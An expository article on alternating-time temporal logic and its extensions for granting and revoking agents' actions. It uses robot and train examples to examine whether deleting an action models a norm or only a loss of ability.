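# Granting and revoking actions in multi-agent logics, and how far this captures norms

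## Modelling what agents can do and what they may do

A multi-agent system is an environment in which several agents, human or artificial, pursue goals and affect one another through their actions. Examples include robots that share a warehouse and the parties to an automated contract. Since the late 1990s, logicians have studied these systems with strategic logics, which are formal languages for statements such as "this group of agents can bring about a particular outcome". A computer can check whether such a statement is true of a given design.

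Most strategic logics describe a system whose rules stay fixed. A newer group has operators that change the system by giving an agent a new action or taking one away. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces two such logics. Since the 1990s, researchers have also modelled social laws, such as traffic rules for robots, by deleting the actions that the laws forbid. Because the same operation serves both purposes, one can ask whether a designer who deletes an action has forbidden it or only made the agent less able. Answering this first requires a precise model of what agents can do.

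### Concurrent game structures

The standard model is the concurrent game structure, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, set out in 2002. It is a graph of states. In each state all agents choose an action at the same moment, and their joint choice fixes the next state. Galimullin and colleagues write the structure as G = (V, ℓ, d, o), where

- V is a finite set of states;
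- ℓ is the labelling function, which lists the basic facts that are true in each state;
- d is the availability function, which lists the actions that each agent has in each state;
- o is the transition function, which maps each state and each joint action (one action per agent) to a next state.

The availability function must give every agent at least one action in every state. An agent that can stand idle therefore needs an explicit idle action.

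Their running example has two robots, r1 and r2, that carry an oxygen tank for Bob, who has a respiratory disorder. The robots move around a circle of three places: the salon (state q0, where they start), Bob's room (q1) and the balcony (q2). Robot r1 can go left or right, but r2 cannot turn, so it can only go left. The tank is heavy and moves only if both robots go the same way. The label *atBob* is true only in q1, and *warm* is true only in q2, because it is hot outside.

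| Tank is in | Both go left | r1 right, r2 left | Both go right | r1 left, r2 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salon (q0) | Balcony | Salon | Bob's room | Salon |
| Bob's room (q1) | Salon | Bob's room | Balcony | Bob's room |
| Balcony (q2) | Bob's room | Balcony | Salon | Balcony |

Only the first two columns of outcomes can occur, since the other two need r2 to go right. Alur and colleagues would leave those two columns out, because their transition function covers only the joint actions that agents have. Galimullin and colleagues keep them in as disabled transitions. The difference matters once somebody gives r2 the missing action, because their model already fixes where that action would lead.

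### Strategies and the operators of ATL

A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each step results from actions that the agents have. A memoryless strategy for an agent is a rule that picks one action for each state, regardless of how the system got there. In the tank model, r1 has eight such strategies (two choices in each of three states) and r2 has one. If each member of a coalition (any set of agents) follows a fixed strategy and the other agents choose freely among their actions, the paths that can occur are the outcome paths of the coalition's strategies.

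In each state, a strategy must pick an action that is available there. Alur and colleagues include this requirement in their definition, while Galimullin and colleagues leave it out, though they clearly intend it. Without it, a strategy that had r2 go right would produce no paths, and any claim about "all its outcome paths" would be true simply because there were no paths to contradict it.

Alur and colleagues originally let a strategy depend on the entire history of play. They also note that, for their basic logic on finite structures, a coalition that can reach its goal with memory can also reach it without memory. This holds as long as the agents always know which state they are in.

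The logic itself is Alternating-time Temporal Logic, or ATL. Its characteristic expression is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, which means that coalition A has strategies such that what follows holds on every outcome path. What follows is always a claim about time:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ ("next"): φ holds in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds at some point, and φ holds in every state before it.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ φ R ψ ("release"): ψ holds up to and including the first state in which φ holds. If φ never holds, ψ has to hold forever.
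- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ ("eventually"): φ holds at some point. This abbreviates "true until φ".
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ ("always"): φ holds in every state. This abbreviates "false releases φ", and since "false" never holds, nothing ever lifts the requirement.

When the tank starts in the salon, the robots cannot get it to Bob in one step, so ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X *atBob* is false. They have only two joint actions there, one that takes the tank to the balcony and one that leaves it in the salon. But ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩F *atBob* is true, because if both robots go left twice, the tank moves to the balcony and then to Bob's room. They can then keep it there if r1 switches to going right while r2 keeps going left.

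The same model shows the difference between until and release. Suppose the robots should keep the tank out of the heat on its way to Bob. The formula ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩ ¬*warm* U *atBob* (¬ means "not") is false in the salon, since the only route to Bob crosses the balcony. But ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩ *atBob* R ¬*warm* is true there. Release, unlike until, does not require the delivery to happen, so the robots can satisfy this formula by leaving the tank in the salon for good.

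What a coalition can achieve also depends on who belongs to it. Robot r1 can get the tank to Bob without relying on r2's help, because r2 can only go left. Robot r2 cannot do the same, since r1 might go right forever. In ATL, a coalition A can thus force a result only if it can do so whatever the other agents do. Alur and colleagues describe this as a game in which a protagonist picks the moves of A, and an antagonist, who sees those moves, picks the rest. A coalition may be unable to force a result even when the other agents cannot block it. In one of their examples, two players each pick one of two moves, and a fact p becomes true if the picks match. The first player cannot force p, even though the second cannot prevent it.

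The coalition of all agents and the empty coalition are special cases. If A contains every agent, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the claim holds on some path, because all the agents together can steer the system along any of its paths. If A is empty, nobody chooses a strategy, so the outcome paths are all the paths that start in the state. Hence ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ means that φ holds forever, whatever anyone does. This is the natural form for a safety requirement that should not depend on any agent's goodwill. In the tank model, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*warm* is false in the salon because the robots could go left, while ⟨⟨{r1}⟩⟩G ¬*warm* is true because r1 can prevent this.

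Older temporal logics had only these two extremes, "on some path" and "on all paths". Alur and colleagues illustrate this limitation with the requirement that no processor should ever be locked out of a memory cell. The older operators could express only that a processor can get access if all the others cooperate. ATL can express the stronger requirement that it can get access no matter what the others do.

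### Can, may and does

The formal work has to distinguish what an agent can do, what it may do, and what it does, although people conflate these in ordinary speech.

A concurrent game structure describes what agents can do, in two senses. An agent can perform an action if the availability function lists it, and a coalition can secure an outcome if it has the strategies to force that outcome. In the salon, r1 has the action of going right, but this does not give r1 the power to move the tank to the right.

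"Does" concerns the one path that the agents actually take. The structure contains all possible paths and does not mark which one is taken. In ATL, a coalition can have a strategy whether or not it ever uses it.

"May" concerns what some rule permits, which none of the four components V, ℓ, d and o represents. Galimullin and colleagues mention advice against exposing the oxygen tank to heat. If we read this advice as a rule, then r1 can set off for the balcony but may not do so. Nothing forbids r2 to go right, so it may, but it cannot. To express permission, a modeller has to add something, such as a label that marks some states as violations or a division of each agent's actions into permitted and prohibited ones.

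A model from the original ATL paper shows how easily a model can lose the distinction between "can" and "may". A train asks to enter a railway crossing, and a gate controller grants, denies or delays the request. Once the train has the grant, it can and may enter, but it can also give the grant up. Before the grant, it may not enter, and in this model it also cannot, because it can only reach the crossing through the state in which the grant holds. A real train can pass a red signal. The modeller has to decide whether to include that possibility, and this model omits it.

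*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a norm as a rule that prescribes what is obligatory, permissible or prohibited in a given situation. An agent violates a norm by acting contrary to it. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre distinguish two main ways for a system designer to get agents to comply with a norm. Regimentation makes violation impossible. Enforcement leaves violation possible but attaches a sanction to it, so that agents no longer benefit from breaking the norm. A ticket barrier regiments the rule that passengers must have a ticket, and an inspector who hands out fines enforces it. Some norms can only be enforced. Grossi and colleagues point out that a library, for example, cannot regiment the duty to return books within two weeks.

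They also separate a norm's content from its implementation. The content is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, doing this leads to a violation state". The designer first marks the violation states, then decides how to keep agents out of them, either by pruning the transitions that lead there or by making those transitions costly. If one method fails, the designer can switch to the other without changing the norm.

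Suppose a norm in the tank model prohibits taking the tank onto the balcony before it has reached Bob. The designer could regiment this norm by deleting r1's action of going left in the salon. Robot r1 could then only go right and r2 could only go left, so the tank would never leave the salon. The robots would comply with the norm, but Bob would get no oxygen. If the norm were enforced instead, they could still cross the balcony in an emergency and take the penalty.

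The two groups of researchers use the word "norm" differently. Grossi and colleagues treat regimentation as one way of implementing a norm, so an agent whose forbidden actions have been removed is still subject to one. Slavkovik and colleagues contrast norms with constraints, and they count regimented systems among the constraints because a norm is something an agent can violate. By their usage, deleting the forbidden action replaces the norm with a constraint.

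### Updates

So far the model has stayed fixed. When the robots go left, only the state changes. An update is an operation that turns one model into another. It is like changing the rules of chess rather than making a move. The usual notation puts the update in square brackets, so [u]φ is true in a state of the present model if φ is true in the same state of the model that update u produces.

Galimullin, Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics*, argue that designers need such operators because they want to know whether a safe system will stay safe after an upgrade. Their example is a contract program through which Anna and Brita swap two assets. Suppose that once both have deposited their assets, Anna can ensure that the swap goes through, whatever Brita does. An upgrade then allows either party to reject the swap. Anna gains an option but loses the guarantee,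 because Brita can now reject too. An analyst can express the guarantee in ATL and check it in the old model and in a new one built by hand, but no single ATL formula connects the two. With an update operator, the analyst can write the loss as one formula about the original contract and try the same update on other contracts.

The updates that matter most for norms are grants, which add actions to the availability function, and revocations, which remove them. Both leave the states, labels and transition function unchanged.

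### P and NP

Two practical tasks in these logics are model checking, which means computing whether a formula is true in a given model, and finding an update that makes a desired formula true. Computer scientists classify such tasks by how the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Model checking for ATL is in P because Alur and colleagues give a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the structure and the length of the formula.

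NP contains the problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not one can find a solution that fast. The textbook example is a logic puzzle called 3SAT. 许 (2026) explains it to newspaper readers, in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, using a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it holds if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches makes every rule hold. Anyone can check a proposed setting by going down the list. Finding one can be much harder, because ten switches already allow about a thousand settings, and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

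3SAT is also NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that one can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether such an algorithm exists.

The question stayed open in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number of switches. 许 reports that OpenAI verified the result with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Little has changed in practice so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculates that the new algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can hold.

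## Social laws that delete forbidden actions

In computer science, a social law is a set of rules that a designer imposes on a group of agents so that they do not interfere with each other. Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a general model of such laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992). In *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), they combined it with a detailed case study of traffic rules for robots.

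### Traffic rules for robots

One motivating example for social laws was a project at Stanford that planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction between them and reprogram them all whenever a robot joined or left. But if everyone programmed their own robot without restrictions, the robots would constantly have to negotiate or appeal to a central controller.

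Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed something in between, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path. This prevents head-on collisions without any negotiation. Each programmer gives up some plans and can in return rely on the others doing the same.

The designer fixes these laws before the system runs. *Social Laws for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ågotnes 2011) contrasts this with letting agents develop their own conventions at run time. Fixed laws give the designer full control but do not adapt when circumstances change, whereas the agents' conventions adapt without anyone overseeing them.

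In the case study, robots move on a grid of n rows and n columns, receive new destinations at random times, and collide if they occupy the same point. Shoham and Tennenholtz's first law makes every robot move constantly along one snake-like route through the entire grid. The robots never collide, and each one can reach any destination in on the order of n² steps. But a robot may have to go around the whole grid to reach a neighbouring point, and its programmer has no choice about how it moves.

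A second law assumes that robots can detect others one step away. It sets up a network of one-way streets on the grid, and the first robot to reach a junction goes first. Further rules govern movement inside the blocks between the streets. If the robots are few compared with the size of the grid, a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes about three times as long. Programmers can still choose the order in which their robots visit several destinations.

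A designer could also prevent all collisions by forbidding all motion. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn against this, and their formal definitions rule it out. In their model, a constraint is a pair (a, φ) that prohibits action a in every state where condition φ holds. A social law is a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. A legal plan picks an action for every state that is not prohibited in that state.

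The designer also marks some states as focal, meaning that agents may need to reach them. A law is useful if an agent has a legal plan that will take it from any focal state to any other, whatever the other agents do. A ban on motion is not useful if getting from one focal state to another requires motion.

A stricter law leaves an agent with fewer actions to plan with, but it also restricts everyone else, so the agent can better predict what its remaining actions will do. For example, a car that turns left at an intersection may complete the turn or collide with another car. If all drivers follow suitable traffic rules, the car will complete the turn. Shoham and Tennenholtz capture this by making the possible results of an action depend on the law in force, so that a stricter law can remove possible results but never add any.

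Several laws may be useful for the same system. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) propose choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible, since this leaves them more room to adjust when their abilities or goals change.

### Behavioural constraints and effective laws

Usefulness in this sense always means that agents can travel between focal states. In *Social Laws in Alternating Time*, van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge let the designer choose any goal that ATL can express. They define a social law as a pair (φ, β), where the formula φ is the goal and the behavioural constraint β lists the states in which each action is forbidden. Shoham and Tennenholtz instead specify these states with a condition. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer extend this approach to conditions written in ATL.

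Van der Hoek and colleagues use a slightly different form of concurrent game structure. Their models have a function ρ that lists the states in which each action is available, instead of a list of the actions that each agent has in each state.

Like the availability function, a behavioural constraint must leave every agent at least one action in every state. The social-law literature calls this requirement reasonableness. Without it, a law could trivially achieve any goal by deleting all actions in the initial state, since no path would then start there.

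To implement β in a system S, one deletes everything that β forbids. The result, written S † β, differs from S in two components:

- ρ′(α) = ρ(α) \ β(α). An action α stays available in the states where it was available before, except for those in which β forbids it.
- τ′(q, j) = τ(q, j) if the joint action j was possible in state q and β forbids no agent's part in it. Otherwise, τ′(q, j) is undefined. Here τ is the transition function of S, and τ′ is that of the new system.

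The states and their labels stay the same. A state that the agents can no longer reach is therefore still part of the model.

Applying the same constraint a second time changes nothing, because the first application removes everything on the list. Applying two constraints in turn has the same effect as applying their combined list, so their order does not matter. However, the combined list may break the at-least-one-action rule even if each constraint obeys it. For example, if a robot can only move or stand still in some state, one constraint may forbid it to move there and the other may forbid it to stand still.

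A social law (φ, β) is effective in S if

S † β, q0 ⊨ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G φ

where q0 is the initial state and ⊨ means that the formula on the right is true in the model and state on the left. In other words, once the forbidden actions are gone, the goal holds in every state that the system can reach, whatever the agents do. Since this is a formula of ATL, an ordinary ATL model checker can test whether a law is effective, in polynomial time. Finding an effective law for a given goal is much harder in general.

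The definition is compatible with two views of what the deleted actions represent. Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that all agents obey the law, and leave open what happens if some do not. Ågotnes treats a law as a label that marks some transitions as illegal, and assumes that agents choose whether to comply. On that view, S † β describes how the system would run if everyone complied, but agents can still break the law. Because the calculation is the same on both views, a proof that a law is effective does not show whether agents are unable to break it or choose not to.

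### The two trains

Van der Hoek and colleagues use a running example of two trains on a circuit, one eastbound and one westbound. Each train has its own track except in a narrow tunnel, where they share one. A train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or in it. At each step it can idle or move to the next of these states, and a train in the tunnel moves back to away. If both trains are in the tunnel, they crash.

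Atkinson and Bench-Capon list all the transitions of this system in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*. In the table below, A stands for away, W for waiting and T for in the tunnel. The first letter is the eastbound train's position and the second is the westbound train's, so WT means the eastbound train is waiting while the westbound train is in the tunnel. The trains start in AA, and they crash if they reach TT.

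| State | Neither moves | Only westbound moves | Only eastbound moves | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | AA | AW | WA | WW |
| AW | AW | AT | WW | WT |
| AT | AT | AA | WT | WA |
| WA | WA | WW | TA | TW |
| TA | TA | TW | AA | AW |
| WW | WW | WT | TW (deleted) | TT (deleted) |
| WT | WT | WA | TT (deleted) | TA (deleted) |
| TW | TW | TT (deleted) | AW | AT (deleted) |
| TT | TT | none | none | none |

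The obvious goal is that the trains never crash. Let *crash* abbreviate "both trains are in the tunnel". The goal is then ¬*crash*, and van der Hoek and colleagues secure it with a constraint β1 that has three parts:

- When both trains are waiting (WW), the eastbound train may not move.
- When the westbound train is in the tunnel and the eastbound train is waiting (WT), the eastbound train may not move.
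- When the eastbound train is in the tunnel and the westbound train is waiting (TW), the westbound train may not move.

The constraint obeys the at-least-one-action rule because a train that may not move can still idle. It deletes the six transitions marked in the table. Three of these are the only transitions that lead to the crash from any other state. The trains then cannot reach TT from AA, so the law (¬*crash*, β1) is effective.

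The other three deleted transitions were harmless. In WT, for example, the eastbound train could safely enter the tunnel just as the westbound train leaves it. But a behavioural constraint forbids the actions of individual agents, not combinations of them. A constraint that stops the eastbound train from entering while the westbound train idles must also stop it from entering while the westbound train moves out.

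A second constraint, β2, forbids either train to move in any state. It also obeys the at-least-one-action rule, since the trains can idle. The system stays in AA forever, so the trains never crash. By the definition above, (¬*crash*, β2) is just as effective as (¬*crash*, β1), although β2 makes the railway useless. The problem is that the goal does not require the trains to get anywhere.

A modest remedy is to add that the two trains together can always get each of them into the tunnel:

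⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩F *eastIn* ∧ ⟨⟨{east, west}⟩⟩F *westIn*

(The symbol ∧ means "and".) This excludes β2, because two trains that may not move cannot leave AA. The original constraint β1 meets the new goal. From WW, for example, the westbound train can go through the tunnel first and the eastbound train can follow.

However, this goal still lets each train depend on the other's goodwill. Under β1, the westbound train could stop in the tunnel forever, and the eastbound train would then have to wait forever. The stronger goal of van der Hoek and colleagues requires that each train can make progress by itself. For the eastbound train, it adds three conditions to ¬*crash* (→ means "if … then"):

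- *eastAway* → ⟨⟨{east}⟩⟩F *eastWaiting*
- *eastWaiting* → ⟨⟨{east}⟩⟩F (*eastIn* ∧ ¬*crash*)
- *eastIn* → ⟨⟨{east}⟩⟩X *eastAway*

It adds the same conditions for the westbound train. The ban on all movement fails, since a train in AA could never reach the waiting position. β1 now fails too, because the second condition is false in WT, where the westbound train may stay in the tunnel.

To meet this goal, van der Hoek and colleagues propose a constraint β3, which adds to β1 a ban on idling in the tunnel. The ban has to exempt the crash state TT, because both trains can only idle there. A train in the tunnel then has to leave at the next step, which solves the problem in WT and the corresponding one in TW.

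They describe the resulting law as effective, but their wording of β3 leaves a gap in WW, which the trains can reach in one step from AA. In WW the eastbound train has to give way, but nothing obliges the westbound train to go. If the westbound train idles forever, the eastbound train can never enter, so the second condition is false.

The law becomes effective for the stronger goal if it also forbids the westbound train to idle in WW. From WW the system then has to go to WT and on to WA, where the eastbound train can enter the tunnel whatever the other does. The extended law leaves each train exactly one action in WW, WT and TW, so in these three states it determines their behaviour as fully as the snake-like route does on the grid. In AA, AW and WA, both trains still have a choice.

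Ågotnes uses a version of the example with traffic lights to show that two rules may work only in combination. The first rule lets a controller give a train a green light only if that train is waiting and the other is not. The second lets trains enter only on green. Together the rules prevent the crash, but with the first alone the trains can ignore the lights, and with the second alone the controller can show green to both.

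### What deletion preserves

A designer who has shown that β1 prevents crashes can add the ban on lingering without checking again that the trains cannot crash. This follows from a general result of van der Hoek and colleagues.

The result concerns two kinds of formula. A universal formula combines labels and negated labels using "and", "or" and temporal claims of the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, which hold on all paths. An existential formula is built the same way, except that its temporal claims are about the coalition of all agents and so hold on some path. For any behavioural constraint β and any state q:

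- If a universal formula is true in q before the deletion, it is still true there afterwards.
- If an existential formula is true in q after the deletion, it was already true there before.

The proof uses the fact that every path of S † β is also a path of S, since each step uses a transition that S already had, with the same result. Deletion also leaves the labels unchanged. If ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬*crash* is true in S, no crash occurs on any path of S, and so none occurs on any path of S † β. The formula is therefore true in S † β as well. For the second part, if some path of S † β eventually takes the eastbound train into the tunnel, the same path exists in S, so the train could already get there. If a formula nests temporal claims, the same reasoning applies from the innermost claim outwards.

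Neither statement holds in reverse. Deleting actions can make a universal formula true, which is how β1 makes the trains safe, and it can make an existential formula false, as when β2 removes every path on which a train enters the tunnel. So a designer who tightens a law can keep earlier proofs of safety, but has to check again whether the agents can still get anything done.

The result does not cover claims about what a single train can achieve, and deletion can change these in either direction. In WW, before any law applies, the eastbound train can make sure that it is in the tunnel at the next step, though it may crash there. Under β1 it loses this ability. The westbound train, in contrast, gains one. Before the law it cannot guarantee that it will enter without a crash, because the eastbound train might enter at the same moment:

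⟨⟨{west}⟩⟩X (*westIn* ∧ ¬*crash*)

is false. It becomes true under β1, because the eastbound train now has to idle. So although deletion creates no new paths, it can give an agent new power by removing the actions with which others could interfere. This is the effect that Shoham and Tennenholtz describe in their example of the left turn.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain why this matters to trains that choose their actions for reasons. Suppose both trains value safety above progress and meet in WW. Without a law, neither can rely on the other to stay put, so both wait and remain stuck. Under β1, the westbound train can enter with confidence. The law favours the westbound train, but the eastbound train also benefits because it gets its turn once the tunnel is clear. This argument assumes that the westbound train will move on, which β1 does not require.

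### Goals that mention legality

So far, the goals have concerned where the trains are and what they can bring about. A designer may also want a law not to forbid a particular action, such as a robot's emergency stop. Van der Hoek and colleagues add a label for each action α, written here as legal(α), which is true when α is legal. A goal can then contain this label like any other.

For the trains, they consider the goal that no crash occurs and that both trains may always move:

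¬*crash* ∧ legal(*moveEast*) ∧ legal(*moveWest*)

No behavioural constraint achieves this, because if both trains may always move, both can move from AA to WW and then from WW into the tunnel. But a constraint can protect one train's right to move, whichever train is chosen. For example, forbidding the westbound train to move in WW and TW and to idle in WT keeps the eastbound train free to move. The westbound train then stays out of the tunnel when the eastbound train is inside or both are waiting, and leaves the tunnel as soon as the eastbound train is waiting.

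Van der Hoek and colleagues add agents, called controllers, that switch the legality labels on and off, so that existing model checkers can handle such goals. They also change the conditions for each action so that an agent can perform it only if it was possible before the change and is currently legal. For goals without temporal operators, they prove that a suitable constraint exists if and only if the controllers have a strategy that keeps the goal true forever while always leaving each agent at least one legal action.

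The labels let the designer separate what an agent may do from what it can do, but only partly. An action can be legal but impossible, such as moving after a crash, but an illegal action is always impossible because legality is one of the conditions for performing it.

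## Operators that grant and revoke actions

With a behavioural constraint, the designer first deletes the forbidden actions and then checks an ordinary ATL formula in the remaining system. ATL-D, which Galimullin and colleagues presented in 2026, expresses this deletion within the formula and can also give agents actions they lacked. One formula can therefore describe a system before and after each of several changes.

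### The language of ATL-D

ATL-D contains every formula of ATL and three new kinds:

- has(a, α): agent a has action α in the current state.
- [φ : α → A]⁺ψ: ψ is true after a grant that gives α to every agent in A, in every state where φ is true.
- [φ : α → A]⁻ψ: ψ is true after a revocation that takes α from every agent in A, in every state where φ is true.

The formula φ is the condition of the update. If φ is ⊤, which is always true, the update applies in every state. The condition can be any formula of ATL-D, so it can concern labels, the actions agents have, what a coalition can achieve, or the effect of another update.

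One pair of brackets can hold several clauses of the form φ : α → A, separated by commas, and these take effect simultaneously. Grants and revocations cannot share a pair of brackets. Combining them requires separate updates, written one after the other, and the leftmost takes effect first.

An update covers only the formula that directly follows it. In the tank model, for example, this formula is true in every state:

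¬has(r2, *right*) ∧ [⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ has(r2, *right*)

The first half concerns the original model, in which r2 cannot go right. The second half concerns the model after the grant.

Updates also take no time. The system stays in the same state while its rules change, so it matters whether an update comes before or after a step. Compare these two formulas in the salon:

- [⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X *atBob*
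- ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X [⊤ : *right* → {r2}]⁺ *atBob*

The upper formula is true, because r2 gets the new action and both robots then go right, into Bob's room. The lower formula is false, because the robots move before r2 gets the new action. At that point r2 can only go left, so the tank ends up in the salon or on the balcony.

The formula has(a, α) means only that the availability function lists action α for agent a, not that the action is useful or permitted. If r1 loses the action *left*, has(r1, *left*) becomes false, and the model is the same whether somebody banned the action or r1's steering broke.

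### The effect on the availability function

Suppose an update consists of the clauses φ₁ : α₁ → A₁, …, φₖ : αₖ → Aₖ. To carry it out, one first works out which actions it targets for each agent a in each state v:

upd(a, v) = the set of all αᵢ such that φᵢ is true in v and a belongs to Aᵢ

All the conditions are evaluated in the old model. The new availability function d′ then follows from the old one, d:

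- For a grant, d′(a, v) = d(a, v) ∪ upd(a, v). The agent keeps what it had and gains the targeted actions.
- For a revocation, d′(a, v) = d(a, v) \ upd(a, v), provided that this leaves the agent at least one action. Otherwise d′(a, v) = d(a, v), and the agent loses nothing in that state.

Every update u can always be carried out and yields exactly one new model, so [u]¬ψ is equivalent to ¬[u]ψ.

A grant can only enable an action whose results the model already specifies, because it does not change the transition function. Galimullin and colleagues introduce their logic with an example in which Bob's medicine is in a stuck drawer. One robot cannot open it alone, but two could if the second robot also had the action of opening drawers. The model must already include a transition for both robots pulling, which is disabled until the second robot is granted the action.

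This works well when an engineer installs a skill with known effects, but much less well when a robot learns something nobody foresaw. Galimullin and colleagues assume that the designer lists all possible actions in advance, and they leave granting new actions to future work.

A grant keeps every path of the old model and may add others, so the preservation result of van der Hoek and colleagues applies in reverse. Every reachable state stays reachable, but a guarantee that held on all paths may fail. For instance, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬*atBob* is true in the salon of the original tank model, because no joint action takes the tank to Bob in one step. The formula becomes false once r2 gains the action of going right. A designer who grants actions therefore has to recheck earlier safety proofs.

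### Strategies after an update

In the updated model, agents must choose their strategies from the actions available to them there. Galimullin and colleagues' definition of a strategy omits this requirement, and the omission would cause more serious problems in a logic with updates than in plain ATL. In the salon, ⟨⟨{r1, r2}⟩⟩X *atBob* would be vacuously true even before r2 could go right, so the grant would add nothing. The problem would be worse for revocations, because an agent could plan to use an action it had just lost and so "secure" any outcome.

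The standard definition, given by Bulling, Dix and Jamroga in *Model Checking Logics of Strategic Ability*, avoids this by requiring a strategy to pick an available action in every state. (The oxygen tank comes from their example of two robots pushing a carriage around a circle.) Galimullin and colleagues' model-checking procedure for ATEL-D also considers only strategies made of available actions, so it is safe to read their definition this way.

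An agent that plans never to use an action also differs from an agent that has lost it. For example, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, by Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, an agent can either wait or take control of a shared resource. If it takes control, it has the resource for one step and can never get it again. Let p mean that the agent controls the resource. While the agent is waiting, the ATL formula ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩G ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X p is true, which means the agent can make sure that it is always able to get the resource at the next step. But the only way to do this is to wait forever.

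The formula is true because ATL lets the agent drop its plan whenever a new strategic operator comes up. At each moment the agent could still take the resource, even though its plan is to wait. Revoking the action of taking the resource makes both ⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X p and the whole formula false.

Ågotnes and colleagues propose a version of ATL in which agents are bound by the strategies they choose. They implement this by deleting, in each state, every action of the agent except the one its strategy specifies. Deleting an action can thus represent an agent's own commitment, as well as a ban or a breakdown.

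### Order, repetition and undoing

The order in which a designer applies behavioural constraints does not matter, and applying one twice has no further effect. Revocations in ATL-D have neither property in general, partly because of how they handle the at-least-one-action rule.

Suppose an agent has only two actions, α and β, in every state, and a designer wants to revoke both everywhere:

| Revocation | What the agent has afterwards |
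|---|---|
| α and β simultaneously | α and β |
| α first, then β | β |
| β first, then α | α |

Suppose an agent has only two actions, α and β, and a revocation has no effect if it would leave the agent with none. If the designer revokes both simultaneously, the agent keeps both. If the designer revokes α first and then β, the agent loses α but keeps β, because β is now its only action. In the reverse order, the agent ends up with α.

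The rule applies separately to each agent in each state. If another agent also has a third action, the simultaneous revocation takes both α and β from that agent.

Galimullin and colleagues mention an alternative in which an agent would still lose some of its actions when it cannot lose all of them. The designer would then have to rank each agent's actions to decide which ones the agent loses. They leave this variant to future work and, for simplicity, treat all of an agent's actions alike.

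Their choice means that a revocation can fail without any warning, and that a longer list of prohibitions can remove less than a shorter one. In the example, revoking α works, but revoking α and β together does not. Van der Hoek and colleagues would reject such a list at the outset, since a behavioural constraint must leave every agent an action. In ATL-D, the designer has to test whether the revocation succeeded, for example by checking whether

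[⊤ : α → {a}, ⊤ : β → {a}]⁻ (¬has(a, α) ∧ ¬has(a, β))

is true. For an agent with only these two actions, it is false.

Under this rule, the order of grants and revocations also matters. In the tank model, r2 can only go left. If a designer revokes *left* from r2 and then grants *right*, the revocation fails and r2 ends up with both actions. If the designer grants *right* first, the revocation succeeds and r2 can only go right.

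A revocation does not always undo a grant, even when both involve the same action, agents and condition. For example, robot r1 can already go left, so granting it *left* changes nothing. If the designer then revokes *left* to restore the earlier situation, r1 loses an action it had before the grant. Now r1 can only go right and r2 can only go left, and the tank is stuck in the salon.

No revocation operator can undo every grant. Take two models that are identical except that the agent has α in one and lacks it in the other. Granting α in every state makes the two models the same. Any later update then has the same result in both, so it cannot restore both originals. To undo grants reliably, a designer has to keep a record of the original model.

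Repeating a revocation can also remove more actions than applying it once. This can happen when the condition depends on what agents can achieve, because the first revocation may make the condition true in states where it was false before. If the condition depends only on labels, repeating the revocation removes nothing more, because updates do not change labels.

Suppose a single agent a is in a system with three states, v, w and u, and p is true only in u. Action α leads from v to w and from w to u, and does nothing in u. Action β does nothing anywhere. The agent starts with both actions in every state. A designer now revokes α wherever the agent can reach p in one step or cannot reach it at all (∨ means "or"):

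[⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩X p ∨ ¬⟨⟨{a}⟩⟩F p : α → {a}]⁻

| State | Actions at the start | After one revocation | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | α, β | α, β | β |
| w | α, β | β | β |
| u (p is true) | α, β | β | β |

At first, the agent in v can reach p, but only in two steps, so the condition is false there. It is true in w, from which p is one step away, and in u, where the agent can stay. The revocation therefore removes α from w and u, which leaves the agent in v with no way to reach p. This makes the condition true in v, so a second revocation removes α there too.

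A designer who wants a stable result can repeat such a revocation until nothing changes. This always ends, because each round can only remove actions and there are finitely many of them.

### The oxygen tank after two updates

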